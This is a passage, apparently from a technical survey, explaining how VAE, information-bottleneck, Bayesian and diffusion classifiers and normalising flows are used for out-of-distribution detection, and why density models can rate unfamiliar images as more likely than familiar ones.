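This integral is hard to estimate, since almost every random code produces an image unlike x. The VAE therefore has a second network, the encoder, which outputs a distribution q(z|x,y) over codes that could plausibly have produced x. Multiplying and dividing by q turns the integral into an average over those codes:

log p(x|y) = log E_q[p(x|z,y) p(z) / q(z|x,y)] ≥ E_q[log(p(x|z,y) p(z) / q(z|x,y))].

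The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. For the numbers 1 and 9, the logarithm of the average is 1.61 and the average of the logarithms is 1.10. The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which splits into two terms:

ELBO = E_q[log p(x|z,y)] − KL(q(z|x,y) ‖ p(z)).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. The first term is high when the decoder can reconstruct the image from its code, and the second penalises codes that are unusual under p(z). The gap between log p(x|y) and the ELBO is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution of codes given the image. Training that raises the ELBO therefore raises the likelihood, narrows the gap, or both.

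### Classifying by comparing bounds

A set of class-conditional VAEs classifies an image by computing the ELBO under each class, adding log p(y) and picking the class with the highest total. This is Bayes' rule with each log-likelihood replaced by its lower bound, so it works only if the gap between the two is similar across classes.

Suppose cats and dogs are equally common and z has two values, "sitting" and "standing", each with probability ½. For one photograph, the dog decoder gives a probability of 0.50 if the animal is sitting and 0.02 if it is standing. The cat decoder gives 0.20 for both. Then p(x|dog) is 0.26 and p(x|cat) is 0.20, so the correct prediction is "dog", with a posterior of 0.57. Now suppose the encoders cannot distinguish the two poses and give each a probability of ½. Both divergences from p(z) are then zero, so the ELBO for each class is the average of the logarithms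 of its decoder's two probabilities.

| Class | Log-likelihood | ELBO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | −1.347 | −2.303 | 0.956 |
| Cat | −1.609 | −1.609 | 0 |

Comparing the bounds gives "cat" a probability of 0.67. The decoders are the same as before, and the error comes entirely from the dog encoder. An encoder that gave "sitting" its true probability of 96% would close the gap. The same problem affects an OOD score based on the ELBO. An image can score low because the encoder handles it badly, even if the model's density for it is high.

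One remedy is importance sampling, which draws several codes from the encoder and averages the ratio p(x|z,y)p(z)/q(z|x,y) before taking the logarithm. In the example, as the number of codes grows, the estimate approaches 0.26, the average of 0.50 and 0.02, and the model again predicts "dog".

### One autoencoder for each digit

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) trained ten VAEs, one for each digit. They used the encoders only during training, because an encoder is a neural network and an attacker can mislead it. At test time, they searched for the best code directly. For each image, they tried 8,000 random codes per class, or 80,000 in total, and improved the best one in each class with 50 steps of gradient descent.

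The VAE classifier was 99.0% accurate on unaltered digits, compared with 99.1% for a convolutional network. The main experiment measured accuracy on adversarial images, with limits on the length of the total change, on the change to any one pixel, or on the number of altered pixels. A second version of the VAE classifier turned every pixel black or white before classifying the image.

| Model | Unaltered | Total change up to 1.5 | Each pixel up to 0.3 | Up to 12 pixels |
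|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| VAE for each class | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| VAE for each class, black or white | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

The adversarially trained network mainly resisted the type of change it had trained on, while each VAE classifier did well on two of the three types. Schott and colleagues warn that such figures may be too favourable, since a stronger attack could exist. The search for codes also prevents an attacker from computing exact gradients, which may have given their model an unfair advantage. To reduce that risk, they designed an attack specifically for their model.

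A model of p(x|y) does not automatically make a classifier unsure about strange inputs, because Bayes' rule keeps only the ratio of the class likelihoods. With the two normal classes centred on −1 and 1, confidence at x = 8 was almost 1 although both class densities there are tiny. Schott and colleagues therefore add a small constant η to every term:

p(y|x) = (exp(αℓ_y) + η) / Σ_c (exp(αℓ_c) + η).

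Here ℓ_y is the bound for class y, and α is a scale fitted with the cross-entropy loss. If α is 1, η is 0.001 and the bounds are exact, confidence falls to 0.50 at x = 8 but stays at 0.88 at x = 1. The constant η restores some of the information about p(x) that Bayes' rule removes.

To test this, they started from noise images and altered them to raise the probability of a chosen digit. The convolutional network and the adversarially trained network both gave high confidence to images nobody would recognise as digits, but the VAE classifier did not. The evidence consists of example images, so it does not show how often the method would work as an OOD detector. Adding η to ordinary convolutional networks did not improve their results on unrecognisable images. We would expect this from the shift argument, because these networks' exponentiated logits need not be small on unfamiliar inputs.

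### Which models use the probability of the input?

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, compared seven ways to factorise a joint distribution p(x,z,y), training all of them on a variational bound. Four are generative, for example

p(z) p(y|z) p(x|z),

where the code produces both the label and the image. Two are discriminative, for example

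p(x) p(z|x) p(y|z),

where p(x) is simply the data distribution and cancels when the model computes p(y|x). These two models have hidden variables and a variational loss, but no information about whether an image is unusual. The seventh, p(z) p(x|z) p(y|z,x), learns to generate images but predicts the label directly from the image and its code.

Li and colleagues computed the class posteriors by importance sampling with ten codes per class, which they consider much more scalable than Schott and colleagues' search. All the models were more than 98% accurate on MNIST. On a two-class problem made from the aeroplanes and frogs in CIFAR-10, the generative models were more than 90% accurate. The generative models were generally more robust to adversarial images. The factorisation p(z) p(y|z) p(x|z) did best on the aeroplanes and frogs. Under a strong gradient-based attack that changed each pixel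 by up to 0.05, its accuracy was 83.9%, compared with between 67% and 68% for the other three generative models.

Li and colleagues also used the densities to detect attacks. One detector rejects an image if −log p(x) is too far above its average on the training data, and another applies a similar rule to log p(x,y) for the predicted label. With thresholds that rejected 5% of unaltered training images, the generative models' detectors caught successful attacks on MNIST once pixels changed by 0.3 or more, which is plainly visible. On the aeroplanes and frogs, the detectors missed attacks that changed pixels by 0.1, although people could see those changes too. The researchers suspect that the decoder's loss, a squared error on each pixel, is poorly suited to natural images.

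The seventh model separates classification from detection. It was less robust than the fully generative models, but its densities detected attacks well. A density can therefore be useful for rejecting inputs even when it contributes little to choosing their labels, as in Smyth's antenna monitor. (These experiments used adversarial images, so they are only indirect evidence about inputs from other sources.)

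### Beyond handwritten digits

Class-conditional VAEs did much worse on natural images. In a preliminary experiment with all ten classes of CIFAR-10, Schott and colleagues' classifier was only 54% accurate. Li and colleagues report less than 50% accuracy for two of their generative models, and 72.4% for a conditional PixelCNN++, a much deeper model that generates images pixel by pixel. The energy-based JEM reached 92.9% on the same dataset.

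The log-likelihood of an image is a sum of contributions from every pixel, and most pixels carry little information about its class. Suppose an image shows a dog on grass. If the dog model scores 5 units higher than the cat model on the animal but 8 units lower on the grass, the image gets the label "cat". MNIST digits have plain black backgrounds, so this kind of error is unlikely there.

Li and colleagues avoided much of the problem by modelling features instead of pixels. They trained variational classifiers on features from VGG16, a convolutional network with 93.59% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their choice of layer kept accuracy at about 90%. These classifiers were clearly more robust than VGG16 alone, and rejecting images by log p(x,y) worked much better than it had with pixels. But the density describes VGG16's features, so it cannot detect anything missing from those features.

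### The variational information bottleneck

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, use a code z and a variational bound to train a classifier that does not model its inputs. The encoder turns an image into a distribution q(z|x), and a small classifier predicts the label from a code drawn from it. The variational information bottleneck (VIB) minimises the average over the training data of

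E_q[−log p(y|z)] + β KL(q(z|x) ‖ r(z)).

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second compares the image's code distribution with r(z), a reference distribution shared by all images. Its value for one image is called the rate, and β sets how heavily the loss penalises the rate. The average rate is an upper bound on the mutual information between images and codes, which is how much the codes reveal about the images.

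A VAE's ELBO also contains a divergence between a code distribution and a fixed one, so the two objectives look similar. But the ELBO includes log p(x|z), which requires the code to describe the image, whereas VIB includes log p(y|z), which only requires it to predict the label. Alemi and colleagues state that their objective has no likelihood term for x, because the setting is discriminative. In Li and colleagues' terms, VIB has the factorisation p(x) p(z|x) p(y|z). (Researchers have also applied the information bottleneck to normalising flows, which do model x.)

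On MNIST, VIB reduced the test error of a simple network from 1.38% to 1.13%. The best results came when the codes carried roughly 10 to 100 bits about each image. When β rose above about 0.01, the error jumped because the codes carried less than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart.

### The rate as an OOD score

For a given encoder, the average rate is lowest when r(z) equals the average of the code distributions over the training images. A trained r(z) approximates that average, so the rate measures how far an image's code is from the codes of the training images. The negative of the rate can therefore serve as an OOD score.

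With a one-dimensional code, if q(z|x) is normal with mean μ and variance s² and r(z) is N(0,1), the rate is

(μ² + s² − 1 − log s²) / 2.

With s = 0.5, an image whose code has mean 1 has a rate of 0.82, and one whose code has mean 4 has a rate of 8.32. A threshold between the two rates would accept the first image and flag the second.

The loss lowers the rate on training images but does not raise it anywhere else, so an unfamiliar input has a large rate only if the encoder happens to send it to an unusual code. In the example with two normal classes, suppose the mean of the code is tanh(x), which levels off at 1 for large x. If s does not change, the rates at x = 3 and x = 8 differ by only 0.005, although inputs near 8 are billions of times rarer.

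The bottleneck may also make this less likely. Alemi and colleagues explain that the second term encourages the code to "forget" the input. This further discourages features that don't help to predict the label, which weight decay already discourages. Apostolopoulou, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification*, take the opposite view and build on bottleneck methods to avoid feature collapse. They argue that the bottleneck encourages informative codes, but the information it rewards is about the label.

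### Tests of the rate

Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (*Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, 2018) trained a VIB classifier on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, using codes with only three dimensions and a mixture of 200 Gaussians for r(z). The classifier's accuracy was 92.8%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary network. The OOD inputs were uniform noise, MNIST digits and clothing images flipped horizontally or vertically. The flipped images are a harder test because they have the same brightness and texture as the originals.

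The table gives AUROCs for the rate and for the entropy of the softmax output. The third column shows results for the ordinary network with its logits divided by 100 before the entropy is computed, a form of temperature scaling.

| OOD inputs | Ordinary network, entropy | Ordinary network, scaled entropy | VIB, entropy | VIB, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.873 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.976 |
| MNIST | 0.732 | 0.889 | 0.832 | 0.927 |
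| Horizontal flips | 0.660 | 0.678 | 0.657 | 0.687 |
| Vertical flips | 0.856 | 0.921 | 0.864 | 0.897 |

The rate beats unscaled entropy on all four datasets. But its average is 0.872, compared with 0.870 for scaled entropy, so an ordinary network with one adjusted constant detects about as well. Scaling changes how the images rank here because temperature affects the entropy of the ten probabilities differently for each image. On MNIST digits, the rate had a clear advantage at a practical threshold, with an FPR95 of 27.3% compared with 41.9% for scaled entropy.

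The rate and the entropy were also high for different images. A handbag with an unusually long handle had a high rate, but the network assigned almost all of the probability to the handbag class. Other images had a low rate and a high-entropy prediction, often split between two types of clothing. Entropy was better than the rate for finding misclassified test images, with an AUROC of 0.912 compared with 0.847. The best argument for having a separate score is that it helps distinguish unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones, which the maximum softmax probability cannot do.

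The results did not carry over well to colour photographs. Cvitkovic and Koliander (2019), in *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning*, trained VIB classifiers on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and used SVHN house numbers as OOD inputs. The rate's AUROC ranged from 0.32 to 0.59 depending on the settings, so it was sometimes considerably worse than guessing. The classifiers were only about 67% accurate, which may explain part of the failure.

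Apostolopoulou and colleagues compared a VIB with an ordinary network and with their own method, the Distance Aware Bottleneck (DAB), and averaged the results over ten training runs. The VIB was 95.9% accurate on CIFAR-10, so weak classification cannot explain its poor out-of-distribution detection.

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.2% | 0.956 | 0.892 |
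| VIB | 95.9% | 0.715 | 0.663 |
| DAB | 95.9% | 0.986 | 0.922 |

DAB replaces the single reference distribution with a codebook of ten. It scores an image by the average divergence of the image's code from the codebook entries, giving the nearest entries the most weight. Training alternates between updating the network, assigning images to entries and moving the entries towards their assigned images. After training, most entries represented one class each.

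The VIB in this comparison also had ten components in its r(z), so their number does not explain the difference. Apostolopoulou and colleagues credit DAB's alternating training and its comparison of whole code distributions, where VIB used one random code per image. In the ImageNet experiment, DAB reached an AUROC of 0.743 on ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 OOD images, compared with 0.642 for an ensemble of five networks. The ensemble classified more accurately, at 78.4% against DAB's 76.1%. A bottleneck can thus produce a good detector if training arranges the codes usefully, but the variational objective alone does not ensure this.

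### Averaging over a network's weights

A Bayesian neural network treats its weights w as uncertain. It starts from a prior p(w) and uses the training data to find which weights are plausible. Exact calculation is impossible for large networks, so variational inference fits a simpler distribution q(w) by maximising

E_q[Σₙ log p(yₙ|xₙ,w)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)).

This is also an ELBO, but it bounds the likelihood of the labels given the inputs. To make a prediction, the network averages p(y|x,w) over weights drawn from q(w). The average is still a model of p(y|x) and does not include p(x).

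Averaging over plausible networks is meant to lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs, because the networks' predictions should agree on familiar inputs and disagree elsewhere. In the example with two normal classes, the exact posterior is the logistic function of 2x. Suppose the slope is instead uncertain, with distribution N(2,1). At large x, almost every network assigns class 1 a probability near 0 or 1, so the averaged probability approaches the share of positive slopes, which is 0.977. This is less confident than the exact posterior, which approaches 1. But the average still rises with x, so it ranks inputs as the single classifier did, and its AUROC is no better.

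The networks in this example disagree too little because they all have the same simple form. A more flexible set of models could disagree more, depending on the prior. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) emphasises the importance of the prior over functions, which the architecture and the prior over weights determine. If the data are enough to identify the true function, the uncertainty disappears on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The paper argues that this creates a trade-off, because assumptions that help a network generalise also reduce its uncertainty on OOD inputs.

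Poor variational approximations could also cause poor OOD detection, so Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, removed the approximation. They studied infinitely wide networks, for which Bayesian inference can be exact, and found that common architectures gave uncertainties that did not reflect how the data were generated. Their results for finite networks were consistent with this when they sampled the weights by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower method that does not restrict the weights to a simple distribution. Better inference over weights therefore does not guarantee better OOD detection.

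Averaging can still help in practice. In Apostolopoulou and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, using an ensemble of five separately trained networks instead of a single network raised AUROC from 0.956 to 0.970 on SVHN and from 0.892 to 0.916 on CIFAR-100. The improvement is modest and requires five times the computation. Like variational inference, an ensemble averages models of p(y|x).

### How a diffusion model classifies

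A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. During training, it receives a noisy image and predicts the noise that someone added. The loss is the squared error of this prediction, and it comes from an ELBO in which the hidden variables are the noisy versions of the image. If the network also receives a label, then

log p(x|y) ≥ constant − weighted average of the squared errors,

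where the weights depend on the noise level. Many models drop these weights, so that their average error only stands in for the bound. If the labels are equally common, the label with the lowest average error is the model's prediction. The procedure has five steps.

1. Draw a noise level and a noise pattern, and add the noise to the image.
2. Run the network once for each candidate label to predict the noise.
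3. Compute the squared error of each prediction.
4. Repeat with new noise and average the errors for each label.
5. Choose the label with the lowest average.

Here is a made-up example with three draws.

| Noise level | Error with "cat" | Error with "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Heavy | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.34 | 0.32 |

The prediction is "dog". The errors differ far more between noise levels than between labels, so using different noise for each label could easily reverse the result. Using the same noise for every label cancels most of this variation.

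The overall size of the errors cancels as well. An unfamiliar image might have errors of 0.84 and 0.82, and "dog" would win by the same margin. As with the VAE classifier, any warning has to come from the level of the likelihood, which the comparison between labels discards. (Whether that level makes a good OOD score is a separate question.)

### What diffusion classification costs

An ordinary classifier computes the scores for all its classes in one pass through the network. A diffusion classifier needs a pass for every combination of label and noise draw. For ImageNet, *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) used a diffusion transformer with 250 evaluations per class for each image, or 250,000 passes per image across 1,000 classes. Running passes in parallel saves time but does not reduce the total computation. The paper evaluated accuracy on only 10,000 ImageNet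 validation images because of the computation involved. At 250,000 passes per image, that subset would still require 2.5 billion passes.

The number of passes grows with the number of classes, so a two-class problem would need only 500 per image at the same setting. For larger problems, a classifier can drop unlikely labels early. For example, it might evaluate all 1,000 labels ten times, then evaluate only the best 20 another 240 times. That would take 14,800 passes, about 6% of the original number. But the first round could eliminate the correct label, because an average over ten noise draws is less reliable.

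*Just Leaf It* (2024) arranges labels in a tree so that fewer need to be evaluated. Its Hierarchical Diffusion Classifier first compares broad categories, discards those that fit poorly and evaluates specific classes only within the rest. Suppose a tree has 40 categories of 25 classes each. Comparing the categories and then the classes in the best eight requires evaluating 240 labels instead of 1,000, or 60,000 passes with 250 noise draws per label. The method needs no further training, and the paper reports a significant speed-up at similar accuracy. Users can trade accuracy for speed by pruning more aggressively. Both worked examples still require tens of thousands of passes per image, whereas an ordinary classifier needs one.

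## Why can a density model rate unfamiliar inputs as more likely than familiar ones?

A density model can fit its training images well and still give higher densities to images from another source. Many kinds of image model give high densities to simple, smooth images. Also, in high dimensions, the densest points look nothing like typical samples. A better estimate of p(x) might not help, because the best test for an out-of-distribution (OOD) input also depends on how probable that input is under the OOD distribution.

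Much of the evidence comes from normalising flows. They compute p(x) exactly, so a low score can't be the result of a loose bound, as it could with a VAE, and the density doesn't depend on short sampling runs, as JEM's does.

### How a flow computes an exact density

A normalising flow is an invertible network f that turns an input x into a code z = f(x) with the same number of dimensions. The modeller chooses the distribution of the codes, usually a standard normal one. The density of an input is then

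log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|.

The first term is the log density of the code. The second, the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x. If f doubles lengths along one direction, it spreads the same probability over twice the width around z, so the density at x is twice the density at z.

For a CIFAR-10 image, the matrix of derivatives has 3,072 rows and columns, and the determinant of a matrix that size is slow to compute unless the matrix has a special structure. Many flows therefore use coupling layers, which work in three steps.

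1. Split the input into two halves, a and b.
2. Feed b to two ordinary networks, which output log-scales s and shifts t.
3. Replace a with exp(s)·a + t, entry by entry, and leave b unchanged.

The log determinant is the sum of the entries of s. The layer is easy to invert because b can still be used to recompute s and t. Shuffling the values between layers ensures that every value changes at some point.

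If the input is (3, 1) and the networks output s = log 2 and t = −5 for b = 1, the first value becomes 2 × 3 − 5 = 1, so the code is (1, 1). The standard normal density there is 0.059, and doubling it gives an input density of 0.117. Training adjusts the networks to raise the average log p(x) over the training images, and it needs no labels.

### House numbers under a model of CIFAR-10

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether such densities can flag unfamiliar images. They trained Glow, a flow built from coupling layers, on CIFAR-10 and computed densities for CIFAR-10 test images and SVHN house numbers. They did the same with Fashion-MNIST clothing and MNIST digits. The table gives bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density.

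| Glow trained on | Familiar test images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

The difference of 1.075 bits per dimension between CIFAR-10 and SVHN adds up to about 3,300 bits over 3,072 dimensions, or 2,290 nats (one nat is a factor of about 2.72 in density). Histograms showed that the whole SVHN distribution had shifted to higher densities, so a few outliers cannot explain the average. The flow also fitted CIFAR-10 almost as well as the original, larger Glow, which reached 3.35 bits per dimension.

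Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal when they trained on celebrity faces and tested on SVHN. A Glow trained on ImageNet gave much higher densities to SVHN than to ImageNet, and modestly higher densities to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The reversal also appeared with a VAE and with the pixel-by-pixel model PixelCNN. It was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. But it did not occur when Glow was trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10.

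Nalisnick and colleagues looked separately at the two terms of the flow's log density, the log density of the image's code and the volume term. The codes of house numbers had slightly lower densities than those of CIFAR-10 images, as a detector would need, but the volume term was so much higher for house numbers that their total density was higher too. They then trained a Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, and house numbers still got higher densities. For such flows, they attribute the difference to the mean and variance of the two datasets and to the curvature of the model's log density.

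### Simple images get high densities

Images of house numbers are mostly a few smooth shapes on a plain background. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports that Serrà and colleagues observed a strong correlation between an image's likelihood and its complexity, which they measured by, for example, its compressed PNG file size.

An identity from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem shows why low complexity can matter even for a good model. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on it. Let P be the familiar distribution, Q the OOD distribution and p_θ the model. The entropy H of a distribution is the average of minus its log density, which is low when the distribution is concentrated. Then

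E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ] = KL(Q‖p_θ) − KL(P‖p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P).

Samples from P get higher likelihood on average than samples from Q only if the right-hand side is positive. A perfect model makes KL(P‖p_θ) zero, but the right-hand side can still be negative if Q has much lower entropy than P. For example, suppose every pixel value follows N(0,1) in P and N(0,0.25) in Q. With a perfect model of P, KL(Q‖P) contributes 0.318 nats per dimension and the entropy difference contributes −0.693. The OOD images therefore score 0.375 nats per dimension higher on average, or 1,152 nats over 3,072 dimensions, and the AUROC is practically zero.

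Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding random noise to SVHN images and scoring them with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 or on celebrity faces. As the noise increased, AUROC rose from near zero to close to 1 once the standard deviation passed about 0.01. The noise did not make the digits' content less familiar, so the original failure must have depended heavily on their smoothness.

### Background statistics and flow architecture

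Ren and colleagues attribute the reversal to background statistics, which can dominate an image's log density. In a made-up example, the animal in a CIFAR-10 photograph contributes −200 nats and the grass behind it −2,000. In a photograph of a house number, the unfamiliar digits contribute −400 nats and the plain wall −1,000. The house number therefore has the higher total log density, −1,400 nats compared with −2,200, even though its digits score lower than the animal.

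*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) showed that low-level statistics are enough to produce this reversal. A single multivariate Gaussian fitted to the pixels of CIFAR-10 captures only the means of the pixel values and the correlations between pairs of them. Its density had an AUROC of 0.02 against SVHN, compared with 0.16 for PixelCNN++, a deep model of the same data.

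Kirichenko and colleagues looked for a cause in the architecture of flows. In a coupling layer, a network uses half of the values to set the scale and shift of the other half. If the halves interleave neighbouring pixels, the network can do well by learning that neighbours have similar colours, which is even more true of house numbers than of animals. Kim and Yoon report that splitting the pixels differently can reduce the problem.

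Coupling layers may make the reversal worse, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because models without them show it too. These include PixelCNN, the VAE and Wang and colleagues' Gaussian. Another is ResFlow, a flow made of invertible residual blocks, which Kim and Yoon used in their main experiments. Its density had an AUROC of 0.03 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

### High density away from typical samples

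In high dimensions, even an exact density can be highest where samples almost never fall. For a standard normal distribution in D dimensions,

log p(x) = −‖x‖²/2 − (D/2) log 2π.

The squared length ‖x‖² is a sum of D squared standard normal values, so its mean is D and its standard deviation is √(2D). With D = 3,072, these are 3,072 and 78. Almost every sample therefore has a length close to √3,072, or 55.4, and its log density is about 1,536 nats below the value at the origin, give or take 39. The origin is the densest point of the distribution, yet the chance that a sample has a length below 27.7, half the typical value, is less than exp(−970). This is because there is vastly more volume near a length of 55 than near the origin, which more than offsets the lower density.

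The thin shell that contains nearly all samples is called the typical set. If the 3,072 values were the pixels of an image, typical samples would look like static and the origin would be a uniform grey square. A density threshold would accept the grey square as the most familiar image possible, but a typicality test would flag it because its log density is about 39 standard deviations above average.

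Wang and colleagues favour this explanation, and their Gaussian model shows that the failures don't require anything peculiar to deep networks. But *The Signal in the Noise* also cites work that rejects it and attributes the failures to estimation error. House numbers are not among the CIFAR-10 classes, so their true density could well be close to zero, in which case a model that gives them a high density is wrong. We can't measure this error because nobody knows the true density of natural images. Wang and colleagues also warn that some energy-based models give house numbers lower densities than familiar images but can still be inaccurate about densities outside the training data. A correct ranking, which JEM achieves and Glow does not, is therefore weak evidence that a model's densities are correct.

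### The same data in different coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that even a perfect estimate of p(x) could not guarantee detection of out-of-distribution inputs, because density depends on how people choose to represent the data.

If inputs follow N(0,1), the density is 0.40 at x = 0 and 0.054 at x = 2. Transforming x with a smooth increasing function divides the density at each point by the function's slope there. If the slope is 10 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, the densities become 0.040 and 0.054, so the second point now has the higher density. The function is invertible, so it loses no information. Other such functions can produce any ranking of the points or make all their densities equal. For example, replacing x with the share of the distribution below it gives a uniform distribution, in which every point has density 1.

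The effect can be large for images. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and someone stores the square of each value. The slope of the square is 1.8 at a bright value of 0.9 and 0.2 at a dark value of 0.1, so the log-density of a dark pixel rises by log 9, or 2.2 nats, relative to that of a bright one. Over the 3,072 values in an image, this comes to about 6,750 nats, nearly three times the average difference between CIFAR-10 and SVHN in Nalisnick and colleagues' experiment. The file format could therefore determine which photographs a density threshold flags, even though the photographs themselves are unchanged.

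### The best test is a ratio

When both distributions are known, the best score is the ratio p_in(x)/p_out(x), where p_in is the density of familiar inputs and p_out is the density of OOD inputs. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other score accepts more familiar inputs while accepting the same fraction of OOD inputs. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

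Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that p_in(x) alone gives the optimal ranking if p_out is uniform. The same holds for some other choices of p_out that depend on x only through p_in(x). In pixel space, images drawn uniformly at random look like colour static, so a density threshold is the best test for detecting static. Photographs of house numbers are very unlike static, so this result does not imply that the threshold will detect them.

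An example from Li and colleagues shows how the wrong assumption worsens detection. Familiar inputs follow N(0,1) and OOD inputs follow N(2,1). The logarithm of the ratio of familiar density to OOD density is 2 − 2x, so the best score is higher for smaller values of x, and its AUROC is 0.921. The exact density of familiar inputs is higher for values closer to 0. Its AUROC is 0.855, because it wrongly flags familiar inputs far below 0, where OOD inputs are even rarer.

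A badly fitted model can detect OOD inputs better than the exact density. If someone models the familiar inputs as N(−10,1), their average log density falls by 50 nats, but the model's density now decreases from left to right across nearly all inputs, and its AUROC is 0.921. This works only because the OOD inputs are on the right. If they followed N(−2,1), the model's AUROC would be 0.079, while the exact density would still reach 0.855. The example shows that a better fit need not mean better detection, but it is no reason to prefer a poor fit when the OOD data are unknown.

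No other single score avoids the difficulty entirely. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) restates a 2021 result by Zhang and colleagues that if many different inputs share the same score, some other distribution produces exactly the same scores as the familiar one. For example, if the familiar distribution is N(0,1), the density of x depends only on its absolute value. An OOD source that makes every value positive but keeps its absolute value would therefore go unnoticed, with an AUROC of 0.5. Jaziri and colleagues extend the result to show that a single score also can't always distinguish two kinds of OOD input. They replace the single score with a set of measurements taken while a diffusion model removes noise.

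### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) extend this objection to nearly all current detectors. OOD detection is meant to determine whether an input came from a different distribution. Scores based on a classifier's features instead measure how far those features are from the training features, and scores based on its logits measure how unsure the classifier is about the label. The paper argues that no adjustment to the scores can remove this mismatch.

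For features, Li and colleagues separate two sources of error. The first is that the network may not have learned anything that distinguishes the two groups. They trained a network on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, where it reached 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537. To estimate the size of this error in networks trained on ImageNet, they trained a linear classifier on both familiar and OOD features. It could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other classes. (The classifier is only a stand-in for the best possible detector, since a non-linear one might do better.)

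The second source of error is irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues used OOD data to choose which directions in feature space to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score improved by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting textures and photographs of plants and animals. A user who doesn't know what the OOD inputs will be can't choose the directions this way.

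Logit-based scores can fail because familiar inputs can be ambiguous and OOD inputs can get confident predictions. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, which makes the network less confident in any one label. The AUROC for separating these photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. Networks also made such confident predictions on images of striped textures that logit-based scores performed close to chance. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%. For BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, FPR95 was at least 95% on sentence pairs based on image captions.

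The paper then examines the usual remedies.

- Combining feature and logit scores helped on textures but gave no consistent advantage on other datasets.
- Outlier exposure, which trains the network to be unsure about a set of auxiliary images, improved detection on most datasets. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on shifted images of known classes, which the network should still have labelled correctly.
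- Averaging over plausible weights helped less as the training set grew.
- An extra class for OOD inputs worked only when the OOD examples in training resembled those in the test. With keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as the OOD examples, the network recognised bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters and mice.
- Larger networks and more pretraining data helped, but slowly. Even the largest, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, had more than 5% error from indistinguishable features on ImageNet-OOD.

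There is strong evidence that these scores have systematic blind spots. It is harder to accept that the whole approach is misguided, because a score can be useful without measuring the right quantity. Li and colleagues themselves describe simple scores such as MSP as still highly competitive, even on the more demanding benchmarks. They would prefer to estimate the probability that an input is OOD, but that requires some assumption about p_out, and they acknowledge that representative OOD examples are often unavailable.

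### When a better fit detects worse

Li and colleagues also tested density models by fitting a mixture of Gaussians to the features that a ResNet-50 computes for ImageNet photographs, with one Gaussian per class and a covariance estimated from the data. They then gradually replaced this covariance with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary. As they did so, the fit to familiar test data steadily worsened, while the AUROC for detecting ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

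The relationship was less regular for flows. RealNVP, another coupling-layer flow, was trained in various sizes on photographs of celebrities' faces, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The models that fit worst detected OOD data poorly, but beyond a certain point, improving the fit further lowered the AUROC.

A more detailed model of the familiar data may capture differences that don't matter to the user. Suppose that the training images are half dogs and half cats, with 1,000 equally common breeds of dog and 10 of cat. Each dog breed then has a probability of 0.05% and each cat breed 5%. A model that captures the breeds perfectly rates any dog as 100 times less likely than any cat. A model with only the categories "cat" and "dog" would be more useful for detecting other animals. Li and colleagues conclude that detection needs a coarse description of the input, and that the right one depends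 on what the user wants to count as OOD.

### Diffusion likelihoods as OOD scores

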